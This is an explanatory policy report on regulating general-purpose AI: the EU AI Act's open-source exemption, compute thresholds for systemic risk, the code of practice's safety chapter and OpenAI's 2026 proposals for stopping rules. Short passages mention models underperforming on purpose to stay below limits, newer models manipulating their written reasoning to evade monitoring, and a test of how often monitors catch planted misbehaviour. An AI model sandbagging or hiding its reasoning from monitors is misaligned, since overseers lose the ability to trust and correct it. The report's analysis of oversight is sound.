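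The EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act do not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe's briefing *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The amended text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also keeps a rule that open-model developers may overlook. Anyone who supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and help they will provide. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The amendments removed the power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU, as the official text on EUR-Lex explains, so the part of the 2025 guidelines that describes this power is out of date.

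### Three releases compared

The three definitions agree about models at either extreme. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI released OLMo in 2024 with its weights, training data and code. Mistral released the weights of Mixtral under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, but disclosed very little about the training data. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 under its own licence, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission and bars using the model's output to improve competing language models.

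| Release | Open Source AI Definition | Model Openness Framework | EU exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo: weights, data and code | Passes | Class I, if all the licences qualify | Yes |
| Mixtral: weights under a permissive licence | Fails: no data information or training code | No class: no data card | Yes, with adequate information on use |
| Llama 2: weights under a restrictive licence | Fails: restrictive licence, and missing data information and training code | No class: restrictive licence | No: user limit |

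The passes and fails under the Open Source AI Definition come from volunteers who tested it for the Open Source Initiative, which stresses that these results are not certifications. The other verdicts follow from the published criteria, and no authority has ruled on them. The EU column is based on the assumption that all three count as general-purpose models. Their providers have until August 2027 to comply with the Act because the models were on the market before August 2025.

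The verdicts differ on Mixtral. Anyone can use, modify and sell it, which is mainly what the EU conditions cover, but outsiders cannot find out what it was trained on. That may not matter to a company building a product, but it means a researcher cannot check whether the training data included the test questions.

The verdicts can also differ over the licence. BigScience, a research collaboration, released the multilingual model BLOOM under a licence that prohibits certain harmful uses. White and colleagues therefore classify it as "source-available" rather than open, and the Open Source Initiative's volunteers thought it would probably pass if its legal terms changed. The Commission might accept the same prohibitions as proportionate safety terms, so a model that fails both other definitions could still qualify for the exemption.

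### Whether developers must publish the training data

Mozilla, Bloomberg's engineering team and the AI research group EleutherAI have endorsed the Open Source AI Definition, according to Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data*. The definition's critics object mainly that it lets developers withhold their training data. One of them, Zaitsev, says in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say* that a model is not open source unless its training data is freely available to everyone. He wants a separate classification for models that are merely free to use.

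The critics have a strong case when the goal is to study a model. An outsider who has the data can search it for personal information, trace a bias to its source, or look for questions from a published safety test. If the developer provides only a description, the outsider has to trust the developer on all of these points. White and colleagues observe that developers hold back data more often than any other component, and that nobody can confirm all of a developer's claims without it.

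The Open Source Initiative replies that a requirement to publish everything would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Hospitals cannot publish patient records, and the law protects much Indigenous knowledge in ways that conflict with open sharing. The meaning of "public domain" also varies by country. All Things Open, a site for open-source developers, adds that EU copyright exceptions allow companies to train on protected works but not to redistribute them, so a developer who trained a model lawfully could break the law by publishing the dataset.

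Publishing sources also puts the developer at a legal disadvantage. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* suggests that closed companies probably trained on the same questionable material as the public datasets The Pile and Dolma. This is much harder to prove against a company that discloses nothing, so the developers who are most open about their data take on the most legal risk.

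The Initiative also argues that people do not need the original data to modify a model. During the drafting, its volunteer groups judged the code for training and data processing more important than the data for this purpose. A user can fine-tune the weights, or retrain without the private data and get a model based entirely on public sources. This argument is convincing for modification, but the definition also promises the freedom to study the system, and a detailed description is a much weaker substitute for the data when studying it.

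The two sides therefore disagree partly about what openness is for, and a standard does not have to settle that. The Initiative's FAQ sorts training data into four classes: data that anyone may reshare, public data that people can inspect while it stays online, data that people can obtain or buy, and data that the developer cannot share. A standard could require the developer to state how much of its training data falls into each class and to give a reason for withholding any of it. A buyer who needs to inspect the data could then rule out unsuitable models, and the hospital could still publish its model. The developer would need to date this information, because links to public data stop working over time.

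### What the label is worth

Suppose a company releases a model's weights for free but requires its largest users to buy a licence. If the authorities accepted its claim that the model was "open source", the company would save the cost of technical documentation and an EU representative while still earning money from those users. A competitor with a genuinely free licence would get the same legal benefit but give up that income. Other companies would then have good reason to add restrictions to their own licences while still calling their models "open source".

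White and colleagues call this mislabelling "openwashing" and blame it partly on confusion about how software licences apply to models. The EU exemption adds a financial motive. The Commission's guidelines describe no approval step before a provider relies on the exemption, so the provider is the first to judge whether its own licence qualifies. The AI Office can investigate later, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

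A checkable definition makes a false claim easy to expose. Anyone who reads the licence in this example can check its clause about large users against the Commission's list of disqualifying terms. The Act allows a company that builds on the model to cite the clause and the list in a formal complaint to the AI Office. The developer then has to defend that specific clause and can't rely on a general argument about what "open" means.

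As with any documentation template, a developer can still supply every component but write almost nothing in the documents. A standard therefore needs to set minimum contents for each document, and someone has to read the documents to check that they comply. The standard should also require developers to state the version and date of each licence, since they could change the terms after many companies have come to depend on the model.

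A committee could avoid most of the argument by leaving "open source" out of its requirements. The standard would instead require a record of components and licences. The developer could add whether the release meets the Open Source AI Definition, which class it reaches in the Linux Foundation's framework and whether it qualifies for the EU exemption. Mixtral would not meet the definition or reach any class in the framework, but it would probably qualify for the exemption.

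## Deciding which models count as general-purpose and highly capable

How much a standard should require of a developer depends on both the model's openness, which determines who can obtain and change it, and what the model can do. To account for what models can do, a committee needs to make two distinctions. The first is between general-purpose models and narrow ones. A program that only plays chess has a known use, so ordinary product standards suit it, and its maker doesn't need to write documentation for unknown companies that might build on it. The second is between the most capable general-purpose models and the rest. Without this distinction, a small team with a modest model would face the same testing and security requirements as the company with the most advanced model in the world, and those requirements would be too strict for the team or too lax for the company.

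The EU's code of practice follows this structure. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes chapters on transparency and copyright that apply to all providers of general-purpose models, and a chapter on safety and security that applies only to the few whose models have systemic risk. The systemic-risk threshold matters even more to developers of open models, because they lose the open-source exemption when they cross it.

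### What makes a model general-purpose

Existing standards mostly define the lower threshold in words rather than numbers. ISO/IEC 22989 describes narrow AI as focused on defined tasks and general AI as handling a broad range of tasks satisfactorily. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is intended mainly for developers of "large-scale, state-of-the-art" models. Inspectors could easily disagree about whether a medium-sized model fits that phrase.

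The AI Act also defines general-purpose models in words rather than numbers. Such a model "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems. The definition applies however the provider releases the model, but it excludes models that are still in research, development or prototyping and have not reached the market.

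The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a threshold based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Commission's FAQ still gave this figure in April 2026.

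The test is only indicative. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets both parts of the test, but the Commission does not count it as general-purpose because it can do only one kind of task. A weather model trained with the same amount of compute fails the test because it generates none of the listed outputs. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still counts as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

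The draft guidelines set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. The Commission raised it after deciding that some of the smaller models it had used as examples were unrepresentative, since universities and non-profits had trained them purely for research. The final figure is based on eight widely used models with roughly a billion parameters (here, the same as weights) each. Their training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. One model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold, while another with only 600 million exceeds it because its developer trained it on about 11 times as much text.

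A developer who wants to avoid the duties might claim that a versatile model is narrow. The Commission considers a precise list of qualifying tasks unfeasible, but a standard could still include a few unrelated sample tasks, such as summarising a contract, fixing a program and answering questions about chemistry. The developer would find it hard to claim that a model is narrow if it does most of these tasks well.

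### The lines for highly capable models

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This is 100 times the threshold for classifying a model as general-purpose. The July 2026 amendments kept the 10^25 threshold, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* shows. The Commission must adjust it as technology requires, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* adds that benchmarks and other indicators of capability should supplement the threshold.

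California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had used the same threshold before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A company may have to meet both California's and the EU's rules. OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both the Californian act and the EU's code of practice.

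In the EU, a provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but it must supply the evidence. It can submit benchmark results or forecasts to show that its model does not match the most advanced ones. It cannot argue that its safeguards remove the risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of managing a systemic risk that still exists. The duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

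The European Commission interprets "most advanced" relative to the models available at the time, but the legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP stays fixed until the Commission amends it. As better models appear, more providers just above the threshold will be able to argue that their models are no longer among the most advanced.

### Estimating training compute

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explain how to estimate training compute from two numbers. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations. To learn from its error, the training software then works backwards through the layers. This costs about twice as much, or 4N, because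 the software has to calculate how the error depends on each layer's inputs as well as on its weights. The total is 6N operations per token, and for D training tokens:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

In mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Parameters in the other sub-networks are not used to process that token, so N should include only the active parameters. The Commission's version of the formula uses the total number of parameters, but it applies to dense models, in which every parameter is active for every token.

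Take an invented model with 400 billion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for each token, and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (50 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The model is above the EU's training-compute threshold for general-purpose models and below its threshold for systemic risk. Estimating compute from all 400 billion parameters would give 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the model over the systemic-risk threshold.

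The developer can check this result against its hardware records by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's maximum speed and the share of that speed achieved in practice. For example, if 4,000 chips, each with a maximum speed of 10^15 operations per second, run for 33 days at 40% of that speed, they perform about 4.6 × 10^24 operations. A large gap between the two estimates would suggest a mistake or a false report. Erben and colleagues recommend requiring both estimates.

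The formula leaves out some operations, such as the extra work of relating words across long texts, but they usually make little difference to the total. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than a detailed calculation. The model is therefore above the EU's threshold for systemic risk and below California's threshold.

The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%. The invented model would stay below the 10^25 FLOP threshold even if its true figure were 30% higher, at 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the estimate were 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be above or below the threshold.

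The EU's two lines also differ in which computation the developer must count. For the general-purpose line, only computation that directly updates the weights counts. For the systemic-risk line, the developer must generally add all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, including the generation of private training data. Suppose the invented model's developer uses the model to write 10 trillion tokens of text and keeps the best trillion for later training. Generating text takes about 2N operations per token, so the 10 trillion tokens, including the nine trillion discarded, add 10^24 FLOP to the systemic-risk total.

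Any training a provider does after release adds to the total, because the Commission treats later versions as the same model if they build on the same initial large training run. The hypothetical model would cross the systemic-risk threshold if its developer added another 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP of training over the following years. A separate rule covers changes made by others and can make them providers in their own right.

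Experts can reasonably disagree about what to include in a model's training compute. If someone merges ten models that each took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the Commission would count the training of all the combined weights, for a total of 2 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, for a total of 2 × 10^24, which is below the limit. They see no evidence that developers merge models to hide compute, but they accept that their rule could allow it. A standard that sets a compute limit without counting rules would let the developer choose how to count.

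### Where compute misleads

Better data, model designs and training methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. Erben and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models as recent examples. As a result, a fixed compute threshold fails to cover increasingly capable models over time. If a new method halves the compute required, a developer can match a model that took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP using only 0.8 × 10^25, which is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

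Training has also changed. Most compute used to go into the initial run on a large body of text, so total compute was fairly steadily related to general ability. DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's compute for later training to improve its reasoning, according to an estimate that Erben and colleagues quote. They say they would probably not have expected such a shift a year earlier. Later training can greatly improve particular skills with comparatively little compute. If developers mostly improved existing models this way, capabilities could rise while total training compute hardly changed. Erben and colleagues think this would make compute thresholds completely ineffective, though they saw no sign of it in 2025.

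A model can also do better if it uses more computation to answer a question, for example by writing out long reasoning or producing many answers and choosing the best. The invented model needs about 10^11 operations for each token it writes, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 5 × 10^13 operations, and one with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes 100 times as many. Its training compute is the same in both cases. Erben and colleagues leave computation used to answer questions out of thresholds for developers because it happens after release. That is fair to the developer, but the user of an open-weight model decides how much computation to use, and a test with short answers may badly underestimate what the model can do.

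Distillation leaves a larger gap in the accounting. The developer trains a small model to imitate a stronger one, often on text the stronger model has generated. The Commission does not require the developer to count the computation used to train the stronger model. For example, the stronger model might have 200 billion active parameters and have taken 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The developer of a model with 8 billion parameters then trains it on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of them generated by the stronger model. Training the small model takes 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and generating the text takes another 4 × 10^23. The total is less than a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold, even if the small model has acquired some of the stronger one's dangerous skills.

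The exclusion makes sense because, without it, every small model that learned from a large one would be assigned the large one's entire computation total, even if it learned only to summarise emails. A developer may also be unable to find out how much computation went into a competitor's model. A standard could still require the developer to name the stronger model and say whether it was above the threshold, without adding up any computation.

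Outsiders often cannot check a compute figure. Erben and colleagues found that developers rarely report training compute, and that among the makers of reasoning models only DeepSeek had given detailed information about its methods. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, estimates from the formula and the hardware method can differ by a factor of two, so the true figure behind an outside estimate of 7 × 10^24 FLOP might be anywhere from 3.5 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters and usually work out how many are active, but the file does not record how many tokens the developer used to train it.

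### Whether to move the line

More efficient training is a reason to lower the systemic-risk threshold, since ever smaller training runs can produce the same dangerous ability, but the growing number of large models is a reason to raise it. Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their forecasts ranged from 25 to 2,007, so the AI Office could hardly use them to plan its staffing.

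Erben and colleagues recommend raising the compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP, reviewing it twice a year, and using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If that pace continued, raising the threshold tenfold would offset only 17 to 20 months of growth, so the reviews would matter more than the initial change.

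The recommendation is sensible for finding out early what new models can do, but less convincing for controlling a particular danger. A model that can help a novice make a weapon doesn't lose that ability when 20 better models appear. Erben and colleagues answer that society may adapt, for instance by using newer AI for defence, but a committee would need evidence of such adaptation for each danger.

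### Other measures

Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions that measure ability more directly than compute does. Scores depend heavily on how the tester words the questions, and most benchmarks cover only a narrow field. Developers can also manipulate scores by training a model on the questions or by making it underperform to stay below a limit. Combining many benchmarks makes manipulation harder but does not prevent it. Developers can measure scores only after training, though they can forecast them beforehand.

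Tests for dangerous capabilities assess whether a model could help cause a specific serious harm. OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework uses such tests and does not depend on legal compute thresholds. In the framework for its legal duties, OpenAI also sorts capabilities into tiers. A model reaches the middle tier for biological and chemical threats if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed year is useful because it keeps the threshold from rising as other models improve. The tests still become outdated, and OpenAI treats the result of a single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI makes the final decision by "holistic judgment", which would be too vague for a standard that outside inspectors have to apply.

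The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. The criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, include parameters, data, compute and the model's reach. The annex presumes that reach is high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The number of users indicates how far a fault could spread, and counting registered users works for a hosted service with customer accounts. But people who download an open-weight model may never register with its developer, and one download can serve a single hobbyist or a company with millions of customers.

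Revenue shows whether a developer can afford to comply with demanding requirements. As enacted, California's law applies some requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, only to developers of models above the compute threshold whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. This protects small developers, but a group with little income can still release a dangerous model.

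A limit on training cost would be closer to a compute limit, since 10^25 FLOP cost roughly $7 million by a 2024 estimate. But each year a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computation as the year before, so after three years $7 million would buy about two and a half times as much. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count salaries and failed experiments.

| Measure | Available before training | Resistance to gaming | Speed of ageing |
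|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, as an estimate | Fairly good, except for distillation and unclear counting rules | Moderate |
| Benchmark scores | Only as a forecast | Poor if the questions are public | Fast |
| Tested dangerous capabilities | Only as a forecast | Moderate; weak testing can miss abilities | Slow for the harm, fast for the test |
| Number of users | No | Moderate for hosted models, poor for downloads | Slow |
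| Developer revenue | Yes, from earlier accounts | Moderate if affiliates count | Slow |

### Compute as a first filter

Compute is the only measure in the table that describes the model and is available before training. Companies plan large training runs carefully because the chips are expensive, so they know roughly how much computation they will use. The European Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main run starts and to notify it within two weeks if they expect to cross the systemic-risk threshold. Nobody can test the model yet, but the developer can already arrange security and evaluators.

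Capability tests can then correct the filter's errors. If a model crosses the compute threshold but proves unremarkable, its developer can use the test results to request lighter duties. This error wastes money and time. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is more serious because its developer may never run the tests. The computer scientist Sara Hooker has criticised compute thresholds partly because smaller models increasingly outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues reply that the Commission can designate such models individually.

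That reply is reasonable for a hosted model, which the provider can restrict after a designation, but designation comes too late for weights that people have already downloaded. The filter therefore needs a second criterion for selecting models before release. A standard could require a short screening test for any general-purpose model that was distilled from one above the higher threshold, or whose benchmark scores come close to those of such models. Only models whose screening results raised concern would need full testing.

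Even a short test is a burden for volunteers, so the committee should provide the test for free, with software that runs on rented hardware. It should also keep the compute limits and the screening questions in an annex with an expiry date.

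## Setting requirements on how capabilities are developed

Once a model counts as highly capable, a standard can require its developer, before release, to state in advance which test results would be alarming, look for those results during training, and record the reasons for going ahead or stopping. The standard doesn't need to list which abilities developers may build.

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice takes this approach. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. The chapter is not a standard, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues caution in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. But its chairs think it could be a starting point for global standards, and a committee could reuse much of the process.

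### The written framework

A company that signs the chapter must adopt a document describing how it will keep systemic risks acceptable. According to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, this framework must cover:

- the points during development at which the company will run quick tests
- the risk tiers and other criteria it will use to decide whether a risk is acceptable
- the safeguards it would need at each tier
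- forecasts of when it will have a model in a higher tier than any of its existing ones
- who in the company is responsible for managing the risks
- whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed, and how
- how the company will update the framework

The item on outsiders requires only a description, so a company can comply by writing that nobody outside has a say.

Suppose a company is about to train a model called Heron. It expects the model to cross the compute threshold for systemic risk and notifies the Commission on 3 May 2027. The company must finalise its framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release. It plans to release Heron on 1 October, so the four-week deadline comes first, on 31 May. The two-week deadline would come first only if the company released Heron less than six weeks after notifying the Commission. After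 finalising the framework, the company has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

### Tiers, trigger points and safety margins

Each tier must describe a measurable capability, and there must be at least one tier that the model has not reached. Heron's company bases its tiers for cyberattacks on 20 simulated business networks. A model reaches tier 1 if it can find known flaws in a single program, and tier 2 if it can take over at least five of the networks without human help. The company's earlier models have all stayed in tier 1. For a tier 2 model, the framework requires the company to monitor all use and offer the riskiest functions only to vetted customers.

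The chapter calls the moments for quick tests "trigger points". A company can tie them to time, training compute, stages of development, or the people and tools the model has access to. Heron's company chooses to test at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the planned training compute. The tests can be automatic and don't have to meet the quality requirements for a full evaluation. Heron takes over no networks in the halfway test but one in the three-quarters test, so the company starts its full assessment early.

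The chapter sets no maximum gap between trigger points. A company with a single trigger point near the end of training might discover a dangerous ability months after it appeared. A standard could limit this delay by requiring a test each time the training compute doubles.

In the full assessment, the company identifies the risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if not, adds safeguards and starts again. In Heron's full assessment, the model takes over four of the 20 networks, one fewer than the tier 2 threshold. However, the chapter also requires a safety margin to allow for weak testing, later improvements and safeguards that people get around. The company had set a margin of two networks, so it treats any score of three or more as tier 2.

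The margin matters because 20 attempts are a small sample. If Heron's true success rate were 25%, exactly the tier 2 level, and the attempts were independent, it would still score below five about 41% of the time. With a cut-off of three, this falls to about 9%. The chapter requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure. A standard could require developers to keep the chance of missing such a model below 5%, which would mean either a cut-off of two networks or more than 20 attempts.

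### Deciding whether to proceed

A signatory may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. The chapter therefore already contains a conditional stopping rule, but each signatory judges for itself whether its model meets the condition. Heron's company adds its tier 2 safeguards, repeats the assessment and decides to release the model.

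The company also chose the 20 networks, the threshold of five and the safeguards. A competitor could set its threshold at 15 networks and release an identical model without extra safeguards. It would have to justify that choice to the AI Office, but the chapter contains no common threshold to judge that choice against. The chapter even allows purely qualitative risk estimates such as "moderate", which two companies may understand differently.

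A company must normally give the AI Office a report on its model by the day of release. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and which developments would undermine that conclusion. It also includes the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months and the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Small companies can give less detail.

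If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, it can accept the full report up to 15 business days late. Heron's company would then have until 22 October, three weeks after the release. It would have to send an interim report explaining why it was proceeding, but that report could leave out the test results. This concession is significant for a model with downloadable weights because the AI Office might find a mistake only after thousands of people have copies.

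### The yearly review

The company must reassess its framework at least every 12 months after release, so by 1 October 2028 for Heron. It must do so sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works, for example after a serious incident or a major change in how it develops models. The review covers whether the framework suits the models the company expects to have over the next year, and whether the company has followed it. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of the changes.

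A year is a long time given that the top model changed about every seven weeks, as described earlier. The chapter partly makes up for this by requiring a new report at least every six months for a company's most capable models. It makes exceptions, for example if the model's abilities have not changed or a more capable replacement is less than a month away. The chairs also wanted the Commission to review the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

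### Forecasting the next tier

Companies need time to build safeguards, so the chapter requires them to estimate when they will reach a higher tier. They can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. In May 2027, Heron's company estimated a 30% chance of having a tier 2 model by the end of the year. Heron reached that tier in September, but this does not show that the forecast was bad, because events with a 30% chance happen fairly often.

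Only a long record can show whether a company forecasts well. A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Heron's company would score (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49. If Heron had stayed in tier 1 all year, the score would have been 0.09. Over many forecasts, a company gets the best (lowest) average score by reporting the probabilities it believes.

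A single company may produce only a few such forecasts a year. The chapter lets providers draw on surveys and forecasts they produce together, which could build a record faster. However, providers can combine forecasts only if the forecasts concern the same event. If one company's tier 2 means five networks and another's means fifteen, an average of their dates is meaningless. A standard could define shared tiers only for forecasting and let each company decide which safeguards each tier requires.

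### Standards as a way to coordinate research

The EU process applies to one company at a time. In 2019, Peter Cihon, a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that international standards could help coordinate AI research and development across countries by spreading safe practices and giving competitors grounds to trust each other. He also noted that leading AI laboratories concerned with these issues were largely absent from standards work.

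OpenAI, at least, now participates in SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, according to its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. The company also supports the Appia Foundation's attempt to make safety practices compatible across companies and countries.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating. An AI company might prefer a general slowdown to a race but keep going because it expects its rivals to. A shared standard can help only if each company can see whether the others comply.

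OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work. It later cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks but said the decision was unrelated to any security incidents.

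### What OpenAI proposed in 2026

In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had already called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run. The company's 2026 proposals differ mainly in how much force such standards would have.

The mildest requirements would standardise measurement. In September, OpenAI called for international technical standards covering capability measurement, human oversight of automated AI research, incident reporting, and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build increasingly capable successors. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, these standards would not automatically create licensing, mandatory reviews before release or approval requirements.

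OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed a stronger incentive in July. He wanted a US-led forum to set accepted standards and give the countries and companies that follow them access to the technology (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). A country that refused could lose access to useful models. This might work on countries that depend on American AI, but much less well on those that can build their own or use open-weight models.

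Other proposals included slowing development. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when necessary. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, then argued that companies' voluntary safety commitments should become widely mandated requirements for continuing development, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, promised that OpenAI would advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop.

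On 30 November OpenAI set out two principles, which its *People must remain in control of the future* presents as a starting point for shared standards. The first is that there should be limits on how far AI can surpass people, though these limits could rise over time. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold.

### Measuring when to stop

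A stopping rule needs something to trigger it. In an essay on 22 November, Pachocki proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Suppose a text has n tokens, and the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The logarithm of its perplexity is then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A lower score means better predictions, so the limit would be a score that developers agree not to go below. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. At about 0.76, models began consistently solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave the correct token rose from about 37%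 to 47% as the score fell from 0.99 to 0.76.

The formula's score depends on how a company's software splits text into tokens, a weakness that a standard could fix. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, so the logarithms add up to −80 for both. If one company's software splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 80, their scores are 0.80 and 1.00, and a limit of 0.90 would stop only the first company. Dividing by the number of characters instead would give both models the same score.

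Other problems are harder to solve, and Pachocki acknowledges several of them, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Companies train on different mixtures of data, so a model trained on more code will probably do better on a test made of code. Perplexity does not correspond to any particular task. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and a small improvement near that score could bring a large jump in ability.

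Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model gains by reasoning step by step before it answers. A company could stop just short of the limit and then make its model much more capable by training it to reason better. A usable trigger would therefore have to combine perplexity with tests of the finished model, as Pachocki's proposal allows.

InfoCom points out that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because the figures come from the company's internal code. A standard could assign the measurement to a neutral laboratory, which would test every company's models on the same secret text. The laboratory would need access to unreleased models and would have to replace the text if it leaked into training data.

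### Where measurement ends

The first threshold in OpenAI's proposal concerns whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI has relied heavily on reading the reasoning that its models write out before they act. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less dependable, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything out and are better at manipulating their own reasoning.

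A standard could specify a test of such monitoring, in which a laboratory plants misbehaviour in 1,000 tasks and counts how often the company's monitor catches it. Suppose the monitor catches 990 cases, or 99%, and performs equally well on real misbehaviour. If the company's AI agents carry out ten million tasks a month and misbehave in one of every 100,000, the monitor will miss one of the 100 cases. The test cannot determine whether one missed case a month is acceptable, because that depends on how much harm the case could do, who would suffer it and what people would give up by waiting for a better monitor.

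The same division runs through the rest of a stopping rule:

| Part of the rule | What a standard can specify | What remains a political choice |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The test and the conditions for running it | The score at which the rule applies |
| Monitoring test | How to plant misbehaviour and count misses | How many misses are tolerable |
| Report | Its contents, recipient and deadline | Whether the public can read it |
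| Halt | Which work must stop and which records prove it | Who can order it and who can overrule them |
| Restart | The evidence a company must submit | Whether the benefits justify the remaining risk |

Ordinary standards also involve political choices, such as how much lead to allow in food. But a standards committee cannot order anyone to stop training an AI model the way food regulators can order a producer to withdraw a contaminated batch.

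A technical standard can therefore provide only part of a stopping rule. A law or treaty would have to set the acceptable level of risk and give someone the authority to order a halt, while the standard would supply the tests and reports. This resembles the EU's usual division between a law and its harmonised standards. Altman also considers the central choice political, saying in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* that society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI may become.

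OpenAI has left most of these choices open. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a starting date. The November post does not settle how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. Without those details, companies could all endorse the proposal and still disagree about whether it required any of them to stop.

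Even an enforceable halt would not stop people from fine-tuning weights they had already downloaded.

### Developers writing their own rules

Critics can reasonably object that AI companies are writing rules to suit themselves. Under the EU chapter, each company chooses its own tiers and safety margins. OpenAI's proposed measure comes from its own research, and its published scores from its own code. The Decoder finds OpenAI's call for a possible slowdown awkward given its goal of building an automated AI researcher.

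OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a US federal law that, as the blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, would require the government's testing centre, CAISI, to evaluate the most capable models but not let it approve or block their release. He finds it unclear what would happen if a test suggested that a model was too dangerous. The law would also override state laws on the same risks, so companies could escape stricter state rules and instead face a federal test that could not block a release.

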